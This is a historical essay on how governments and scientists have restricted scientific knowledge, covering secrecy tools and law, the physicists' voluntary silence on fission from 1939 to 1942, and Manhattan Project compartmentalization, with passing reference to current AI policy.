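# Restricting Scientific Knowledge: Secrecy and Technology Control from the Manhattan Project to AI

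## What governments restrict, and with what tools

Since 1939, governments and scientists have tried to keep certain scientific and technical knowledge from spreading because they feared what an enemy or rival would do with it. The first case was nuclear fission, and later ones include cryptography and jet engines. Officials and companies now argue over similar limits on artificial intelligence (AI). The older cases offer evidence on whether a state, or a profession acting on its own, can keep useful knowledge from spreading, for how long, and with what drawbacks.

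Most restrictions aim to lengthen lead time, the period between one party's gaining a capability and a rival's gaining it. A restriction that fails after five years may still have done its job if those were the years that mattered. A rival can shorten the lead by spying, by buying what it needs, or by reading whatever the other side still publishes. It can also rediscover the secret result independently, which no guard or law at home can prevent.

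The American government had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised the one it developed, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

### Four things a state can restrict

Physics results, blueprints, welding skills and uranium can all help to build a weapon, but they spread in different ways.

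Of the things governments restrict, ideas and results spread most easily. It takes only one sentence to explain that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it and releases more neutrons. Once that sentence was out, nobody could take it back, and a physicist who heard it in 1939 could check it with equipment that many university laboratories already owned.

A written design, such as the drawings of a bomb with their dimensions and materials or the source code of a program, is longer and much harder to guess. There is more for secrecy to protect, but a spy with a camera can copy all of it. Building from a stolen design still takes work. Rindzevičiūtė's introduction to the roundtable quotes the historian Michael Gordin on the first Soviet atomic bomb. Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so the builders had to measure the properties of their own materials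 even in the few cases where they had full American details.

Building a technology can require skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A machinist, for example, may hear that a cutting tool is about to fail but be unable to explain how. A rival who wants this skill must hire the machinist, train alongside them, or repeat the years of trial and error.

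Practised skill became a concern of American policy in the 1970s. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of the electronics company Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how. Finished products mattered less, it argued, unless they had direct military value (Mitchel Wallerstein, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, 1982). A country that learns the production "recipe" for a computer can keep making more, instead of having only the one it bought. Know-how in Bucy's sense is broader than tacit knowledge, because engineers can write down much of a recipe.

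Physical inputs are the materials and machines needed to make a technology, such as uranium or the precision grinders that shape ball bearings. They are easier to control than ideas because customs officers can inspect shipments, and because a seller who ships uranium has less of it left, while someone who sells an idea still has it. But many physical inputs are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so controlling them also restricts ordinary trade.

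### Who imposes each restriction, and on whom

Under voluntary silence, researchers agree to withhold results, or journal editors agree to delay papers, without any law requiring it. Physicists working on fission did this early in the Second World War. Such an agreement can start with a few letters, before any official understands the science. But it binds only those who join, and the penalty for breaking it is the disapproval of colleagues, so one laboratory that publishes anyway can undo it.

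Governments classify information by formally marking it secret, which limits who may lawfully see or disclose it. American presidents have set the rules by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022); before the New Deal the military made its own. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether the official expects its release to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To see it, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it normally doesn't apply to the work of a privately funded physicist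 without a clearance. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information on nuclear weapons and fissile material, called Restricted Data, is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, find that the United States punishes leaks under a patchwork of laws, with no single statute covering all of them. Prosecutors rely mostly on the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison for unauthorized disclosure of defence information. Someone who passes such information to a foreign government, intending or expecting it to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, can be imprisoned for life. In some cases, including those that directly concern nuclear weapons, the maximum penalty is death. Many of these provisions apply to everyone, not only officials,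 but as of 2023 the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organization for receiving and publishing leaked secrets.

Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task. Project managers and security officers impose it on people who already have clearances. Violations can be prosecuted under the same criminal law, but the usual penalty is loss of access, and often of the job that depends on it. The strictest modern form is the special access program, which only a few senior officials may create. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect the information well enough. Compartmentalization limits how much a spy in one compartment can reveal, but it also means that an engineer who does not know what a part is for may not notice that it will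 fail in that use.

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, and it can fall on a private citizen who has never worked for the government. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the procedure:

1. The patent office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security.
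2. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order and withhold the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires it.

A secrecy order covers the invention in any form, so the inventor cannot publish it as a paper. The US Patent and Trademark Office's manual, *Secrecy Orders* (2022), requires the inventor to warn any American in the country who has already seen the idea. If a foreigner has seen it, the inventor must not tell them about the order and must report the disclosure to the office. The inventor may petition against the order, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask the responsible agency for compensation. Wilful disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *§ 186. Penalty*.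 In fiscal year 1979, according to Wallerstein, defence agencies reviewed about 5 percent of more than 100,000 patent applications, which led to 243 new orders, and officials renewed some 3,300 old ones.

Prepublication review lets an authority object to a paper or ask for changes before it is published. It can be compulsory for people who have signed agreements to handle secrets, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book that he had not submitted. Researchers outside government have mostly met a voluntary version, in which a government body reads drafts and recommends cuts, and an author who refuses breaks no law. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) names cryptography and biotechnology as fields where the US government has introduced screening. A June 2026 executive order similarly encourages AI developers to give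 the government and certain infrastructure operators 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Export controls require a licence for sending goods, software or technical information abroad. The United States has had them in some form since July 1940. The State Department licenses military items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use ones. The controls bind companies, universities and individuals. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*, and the bureau can also bar an offender from exporting. One country's licence rules achieve little if another country sells the same machine, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up a coordinating committee, COCOM, to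 agree on what to keep from the communist bloc. Membership was voluntary, and each government applied the agreed lists through its own policy, sometimes quite differently from other members.

Export controls also apply inside the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, counts conversations, a look at the specifications and hands-on training as releases. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule therefore covers practical skill as well as documents. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents are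 exempt, as is fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The line between exempt and controlled exchange can be unclear. In February 1980 the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence before it admitted scientists from communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage.

### Why scientists publish, and what silence costs

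All these tools conflict with the ordinary practice of science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described four norms that he thought held science together. They included the common ownership of findings, which he called communism, and organized skepticism, the habit of testing every claim regardless of who makes it. These were ideals, and in practice scientists guard unfinished results from competitors and companies keep trade secrets. Still, there are good reasons for the norm of publication.

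Secrecy makes scientific results harder to check. When a result is public, outsiders can repeat the experiment or recheck the algebra and find mistakes. Fewer people can examine a secret result, and some of them may not want it checked. Sudha Setty, a law professor who took part in the roundtable on Wellerstein's book, points out that officials have used nuclear secrecy to cover up inefficiency and malfunction as well as to protect the country. The 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, which suggests that some are tempted to do so.

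Voluntary silence is fragile partly because scientists win recognition largely by publishing first, and jobs and grants follow recognition. A researcher who keeps silent gives up that recognition, and it may go to someone abroad.

Researchers also build on what they can read. After the Second World War, the American government released much of the radar research done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wallerstein judges that universities and industry benefited enormously. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both declassified parts of their research on nuclear fusion, and he says specialists generally credit this with moving the field forward. Wallerstein measures neither gain and warned that he had not been able to check every event in detail, so these are only informed judgements. The radar publications also helped Soviet engineers, which shows why governments hesitate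 to release such research.

Restrictions on people do similar harm. Under the strict American visa laws of the early 1950s, some European scientists received their visas only after the meeting they had planned to attend was over.

### The evidence, and where it is weak

Nobody can rerun the 1940s without secrecy. Judgements about whether a restriction worked therefore rest on indirect evidence of several kinds.

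Archives such as the letters of the fission physicists and the files of the Manhattan Project are good evidence of what people intended, but they cannot show what would have happened if everyone had gone on publishing. Rivals' records are more useful for that because they reveal what German or Soviet scientists knew and when. However, some of these records were written afterwards by people with reputations to defend, and intelligence services choose which files to release.

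Statutes and court rulings set out what a government may forbid, but they are a poor guide to how often officials use that power or whether a secret had already leaked. Experiments can directly test whether capable outsiders can work out a secret from public sources. Their realism is limited, however, because they involve few people and produce designs on paper rather than working devices.

Economists can use patent statistics to compare hundreds of suppressed inventions with similar ones that stayed public, but officials suppress inventions that look important, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Researchers can also compare industries across countries to study why some still struggle to build good jet engines after decades of effort. These comparisons capture long delays that archives don't record, but shortage of money, poor management and the difficulty of the task also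 cause delay, and their effects are hard to separate from those of controls. The current controls on AI provide the most relevant evidence but also the least settled, since their effects take years to appear and many of those reporting on them stand to gain or lose from the conclusions.

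## How physicists stopped publishing on fission, 1939 to 1942

Nuclear secrecy began among physicists, more than three years before the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project. Its main advocate was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had no job or home in early 1939. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign for secrecy in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), using the physicists' letters and cables and later interviews.

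Szilard had wanted restrictions on publishing since 1935, before anyone knew that uranium could split. He suspected that some element might sustain a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more, and he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

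The news of fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons to cause at least one more, and nobody yet knew whether it released any. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

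### Paris refuses

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his fission experiments, but said nothing about secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

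The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed for delay. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, he concluded that there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction could work. He also thought Columbia could pressure Joliot into withholding his results by keeping silent itself, because it would then know what Joliot published while he would not know what Columbia had found.

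At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts but went along. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined the plan.

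Joliot's group called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and on 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. The French had learned that an American news service had already announced the Carnegie group's observation of neutrons from uranium. Those were delayed neutrons, a by-product too scarce to sustain a chain reaction, but to the French it looked as if the Americans were publishing while asking others to stop. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the French decision to a letter in the *Physical Review*. The cables, which mention the news service, are better evidence.

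The French physicists later recalled other reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. His group doubted that everyone would keep the pact, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, was being promoted by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They thought they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb, if others published first. They also believed that copies of the private manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Part of this account comes from testimony that Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski gave in 1967 to an American board on patent compensation, so it is less reliable than the cables.

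On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Weart judged that Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success" and that its failure was disastrous.

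He has a good argument for the first half of that. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were running this kind of experiment, so they could probably have kept the number out of print for a while. But they could not have hidden the subject. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb of terrible power had come closer. By early October, scientists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Fission had also been discovered in Germany, and German physicists could have made the neutron measurement themselves. An agreement in April 1939 might have delayed the alarm in Berlin by some months, but it would also have delayed it in London.

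### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly carried on. In February 1940 Szilard, acting on his own, sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He realized that silence hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, that they receive extra salary to compensate. The committee took no action on secrecy, but in April an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

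Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who knew Szilard, found a way to do that through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. After the council agreed to set up a committee on publications, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. The procedure, as Smyth and Weart describe it, ran as follows:

1. The author sent a paper to a journal as usual, and the journal recorded the date.
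2. If the editor doubted whether to print it, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the parent committee.
3. Breit mailed it to the members of his subcommittee on uranium, who included Briggs and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and asked whether the journal should publish.
4. Breit told the editor the outcome. The journal printed harmless papers and held sensitive ones, which went only to a limited number of researchers.
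5. Breit expected the held papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Within a year 237 journals in every field with a bearing on defence were cooperating. Breit recalled in an interview, AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), that he and his colleagues trusted one another without official clearances. He called his subject isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and he left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against Szilard. His memory was not perfect, since he named the wrong man as chairman of the parent committee. Briggs was a government official, so Weart slightly overstates the case when he writes that the physicists ran the system with no government participation.

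The plan that failed in 1939 worked in 1940 mainly because the war had changed what physicists feared. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. By then German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. The French had also stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet no longer risked the French publishing a discovery first. Few laboratories could do the work, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so Breit did not have to find and persuade each author separately.

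Secrecy also caused problems in the United States. In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, Arvin Quist judges that Breit's secretiveness about research on fast neutrons probably delayed the American bomb effort significantly. He thinks Briggs's failure to pass on a draft of a British report that found a bomb feasible did too. In May 1942 Breit resigned from the Chicago laboratory where he was coordinating the fast-neutron research, partly because he thought its security was too lax. By then few papers were reaching his committee, because most physicists had moved into war work. Military secrecy soon covered the bomb project.

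### One new element in print, another held back

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not readily sustain a chain reaction. Turner predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element that would readily sustain one. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. At Szilard's request, he asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

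Then the journal's 15 June issue carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made element 93, neptunium. This was the first step on Turner's route, but they had not connected their work with fission. The British government protested through its embassy, according to Quist, and the outcry helped Breit win support. The episode also exposed a weakness in voluntary silence, which depends on an author or editor noticing that a result is dangerous.

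Withholding the paper might not have delayed others for long. In Tokyo, Nishina, Yasaki and colleagues (1940) had already concluded in a report dated 3 May that two radioactive forms of uranium decayed into a very long-lived element 93. None of the groups that Szilard had tried to organize included physicists in Japan.

The discovery of plutonium, element 94, shows how the arrangement worked when authors did hold back. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues at Berkeley sent the *Physical Review* a letter. They had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and some of it seemed to decay into a new element. They confirmed this in a second letter in March, but the journal printed neither. The group then showed that one form of plutonium splits under slow neutrons, as the rare uranium-235 does, and so might serve as a bomb's explosive.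 Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that they kept this secret voluntarily while working on their own research.

Five years later Tate had 18 withheld papers and letters to release. His correspondence, described in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), shows that nobody was sure who had to approve their release. In March 1946 he gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to object. Condon thought that more delay would only hinder research, but the "spy scare hysteria" of the time made him cautious, so he referred Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would, because the Espionage Act might apply. He suggested an army officer to ask,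 but the file ends there and doesn't show whether Tate did.

Both plutonium letters appeared in the April 1946 issue. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), carried a note that the journal had received it on 28 January 1941 and that it had been "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Despite the delay, Seaborg and McMillan received credit for their work and shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A later paper on the properties of plutonium appeared only after cuts to meet declassification standards, according to its printed note, which Bernstein quotes in *Secrets*, his review of Wellerstein's book. The army asked Szilard not to publish his 1940 reactor paper for the time being, although he had written it before the government began paying for uranium research.

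### Did silence mislead the Germans about graphite?

The best-known claim about what the physicists' silence achieved concerns a single measurement. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium-235, but absorbs hardly any itself. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found by measurement that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, made the same request.

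Quist calls this probably the most important paper the scientists withheld. In his account, German physicists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and gave up on graphite for the rest of the war. They turned instead to heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, and never had enough of it for key experiments. He argues that their weapons effort might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American figure. Mark and Scher (2025) quote this story in *Governing AI R&D* while discussing whether governments should classify AI research.

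Other countries' choices give it some support. According to Weart, Soviet physicists did not at first take carbon seriously either. The British thought it an unlikely moderator, following French physicists who had committed to heavy water before fleeing to England. So not every competent group already knew the Columbia result or would have found it quickly.

Historians have since doubted that the measurement error determined Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite. Some German scientists reasonably suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, since traces of boron absorb so many neutrons that they can make good graphite look useless. Cost and supply also favoured heavy water. Germany had captured the Norwegian plant that made it, whereas a graphite reactor would have needed many tons of exceptionally pure material. An American paper would have corrected the error, but Germany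 would still have needed a supply of pure graphite.

The silence probably deprived the Germans of an easy correction, but it is much less certain that they would have used it to build a reactor, let alone a bomb. The captured German report on carbon, dated January 1941, records what two physicists measured but doesn't show what their superiors would have funded if the number had been right. Secrecy also helped only because the Germans had made a mistake, since a careful measurement on purer graphite would have given them the withheld result.

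### A gap that a reader could see

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, without a neutron striking it, so he knew what ought to have been there. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its research and build one too. Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's leader, said that the lack of any American response to the spontaneous fission discovery helped convince the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way. The physicist Herbert York recorded the remark, and JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes it.

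The Americans had hardly hidden the gap in publication. TIME reported that the National Academy and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of scientific journals. It also reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

It is harder to say how much Flerov's letter mattered. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, so Stalin did not have to rely on missing articles as evidence. The gap in publication showed that a project probably existed, but not how to build a reactor, and the figure for carbon stayed private. Breit's committee could not easily have filled the gap by approving more harmless papers, because most of the people who might have written them had left for war work.

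## Inside the Manhattan Project: compartments and controlled sharing

When the US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, keeping papers out of journals became a small part of keeping the project secret. The army had to build factories and a weapons laboratory without letting most of the builders learn what the sites were for. Some 130,000 people took part, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, reports the historian Alex Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. On those figures, about 1,300 people knew.

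Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to exchange results because the bomb's design depended on measurements physicists were making in several cities. The project therefore needed rules for sharing results as well as for keeping them secret.

### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's regulations limited employees to the information their job required. Managers had to organize staff, as far as possible, into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

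The civilian agency that had run the uranium research already used compartments, mostly in research organizations. The army extended them to factories and suppliers. Engineers split up blueprints so that nobody saw more of a plant than necessary. Equipment orders required suppliers to make and assemble each item in different places, and plant managers bought raw materials from several firms to hide what the materials were for. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*.

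Groves wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning of the project, because they might speed up their own work or sabotage American plants. He also wanted the first bomb to come as a surprise, and he wanted to keep the knowledge from the Soviet Union and, in his words, "all other nations". Finally, he thought compartments made people more efficient, because they stuck to their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity.

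Some exchange was unavoidable. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research in Chicago. They agreed on what the two laboratories could tell each other:

1. The laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both.
2. Some information was off limits altogether, in categories that included production reactors, military weapons and timetables.
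3. Only people whom the agreement named could take part.
4. They could use formal reports, secret letters or visits. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

For anything that such agreements did not cover, scientists had to ask Groves or his district engineer for permission.

Compartmentalization probably drew more criticism than any other security measure. In December 1942 Compton worried that too little exchange of information was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb, and he suggested exempting more senior people from the rules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back".

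Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that without compartmentalization the scientists could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said they were slow to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 because the facts they needed to combine were in different compartments. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard had a stake in the argument. Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, notes that Szilard and other scientists argued very hard in late 1945 that secrecy was counterproductive. Compton's complaint is better evidence that a problem existed, because he made it at the time and in private, but he did not say how long the delays were. The physicist James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, though he thought it had wasted talent and "precious time".

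### Fences, clearances and cover stories

The army chose remote places for its most sensitive work. Los Alamos stood on a mesa in New Mexico, the uranium plants were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors were at Hanford in Washington State. At Los Alamos, censors also read the mail. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that residents "volunteered" to leave their outgoing letters unsealed. The rules allowed them to criticize the administration, so he won a bet by describing a hole in the fence, and where to find it, in a letter that the censors let through.

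Security officers investigated employees before clearing them for secret work, but Groves weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. Oppenheimer was the hardest case. He had given money to Communist-supported causes until 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, "irrespective of the information" in the files, because he considered him essential. Groves was less lenient with people he could spare. When Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's students, came under suspicion, Groves took away his draft deferment, although Wellerstein considers the suspicions fairly ungrounded.

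By the end of the war the project had eleven branch intelligence offices around the country. Its agents posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Bodyguards accompanied the leading scientists, and Pash had suggested that Oppenheimer's guards also monitor him.

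The project's official history counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone without authorization. Most seem to have been careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). An employee who talked usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Some leads proved harmless. In 1943, agents investigated Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The history attributes employees' silence mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. That explanation may be self-flattering, but the project could hardly have policed so many conversations by force. Its agents found no confirmed case of enemy sabotage, but they didn't discover the Soviet spies at Los Alamos until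 after the war.

Code names covered places, materials and people. Los Alamos was Site Y, and Arthur Compton travelled as A. H. Comas. Plutonium was 94, its atomic number, so a physicist could soon have worked out the code. At Oak Ridge, William Wilcox, a chemist just out of college, had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006). Officials gave a plausible but false account of the process and its product to workers at the electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium isotopes with huge magnets.

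The government also patented the project's inventions in secret. Scientists assigned their rights to it, and the Patent Office held the applications under secrecy orders. This gave the government a legal claim against anyone who later filed for the same invention, without disclosing the invention. Enrico Fermi and Szilard's application for a nuclear reactor was filed in December 1944, but the patent was not issued until May 1955.

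Politicians had no automatic right to know either. At first the project drew on money that Congress had already granted to the army's engineers. By early 1944 its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to hide without help. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June, and all seven agreed to help get the money through quietly. According to Shapin, the project's managers also wanted secrecy because they feared that elected officials might decide the bomb was a waste of money. Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of extravagance, demanded to see the plants in February 1945, and that May the army took him and four colleagues around Oak Ridge. President Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, who learned of the project only when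 he became president.

### Oppenheimer's exception

Los Alamos was created partly to solve the problems that separation caused. In 1942, groups in different places were calculating how a bomb might work. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history, judged that the lack of a single organization in one place seriously hampered even this early work and would have made designing the weapon impossible (quoted in Los Alamos Science, 1983).

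After bringing the scientists together, Groves still wanted compartments inside the laboratory, because anyone who understood the whole design could betray it. Oppenheimer told him that technical progress required scientists to talk freely across specialities. A physicist measuring neutrons needed to know the design to tell which measurements mattered most, and the designers needed the measurements to choose the bomb's shape.

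Oppenheimer won the argument for freer discussion within Los Alamos. New arrivals heard lectures on everything his group had worked out about the bomb at Berkeley, and at a weekly colloquium the heads of the research divisions described their problems and asked for suggestions. The site's isolation made this easier for Groves to accept, because scientists who knew the whole plan lived behind a fence on a mesa, where censors read the mail and there were few outsiders to tell. The limits on exchange with other sites remained. In the weeks after the June 1943 agreement with Chicago, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller both worried that Los Alamos had too little contact with related work elsewhere.

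The laboratory's crisis of 1944 suggests that Oppenheimer was right that openness would speed the work. That summer its physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Chemists, explosives experts and theorists who already knew the overall aim could change direction faster than people who knew only their own task. But the laboratory also had strong leadership, priority for supplies and many exceptionally able scientists, so openness does not fully explain how quickly it changed course.

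Feynman told a smaller story in favour of openness. Before Los Alamos was ready, his group leader at Princeton sent him to Chicago to ask each team about its problems. Feynman suggested a different method to one man, who then solved in half an hour a problem that had occupied his team for three months. The account may be flattering, since Feynman was describing his own idea.

Openness also weakened security. The National Counterintelligence Center judged that Soviet spying yielded more useful information at Los Alamos than at any other site. Stricter compartments might have reduced the loss, but a theorist working on implosion would still have needed to know about it.

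### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge plants separated uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, but their staff did not know what made the product dangerous to store. Enough uranium-235 in one place starts a chain reaction by itself. The amount required, called the critical mass, is much smaller when the uranium is dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. A tank of solution can therefore give off deadly radiation with far less uranium than a bomb needs.

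According to Feynman's 1976 account, Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, and the chemists there kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch them work. The army objected that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually relented. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

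According to Feynman, the army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once, but they did not know that water reduced the amount needed for a chain reaction.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place where uranium might accumulate. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and the other, led by Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. The physicist who was to deliver the results caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found more danger than Segrè had reported, including large stocks of boxes on both sides of a wall. A wall does little to stop neutrons, but the guards and clerks who stored the boxes would have had no reason to know that.

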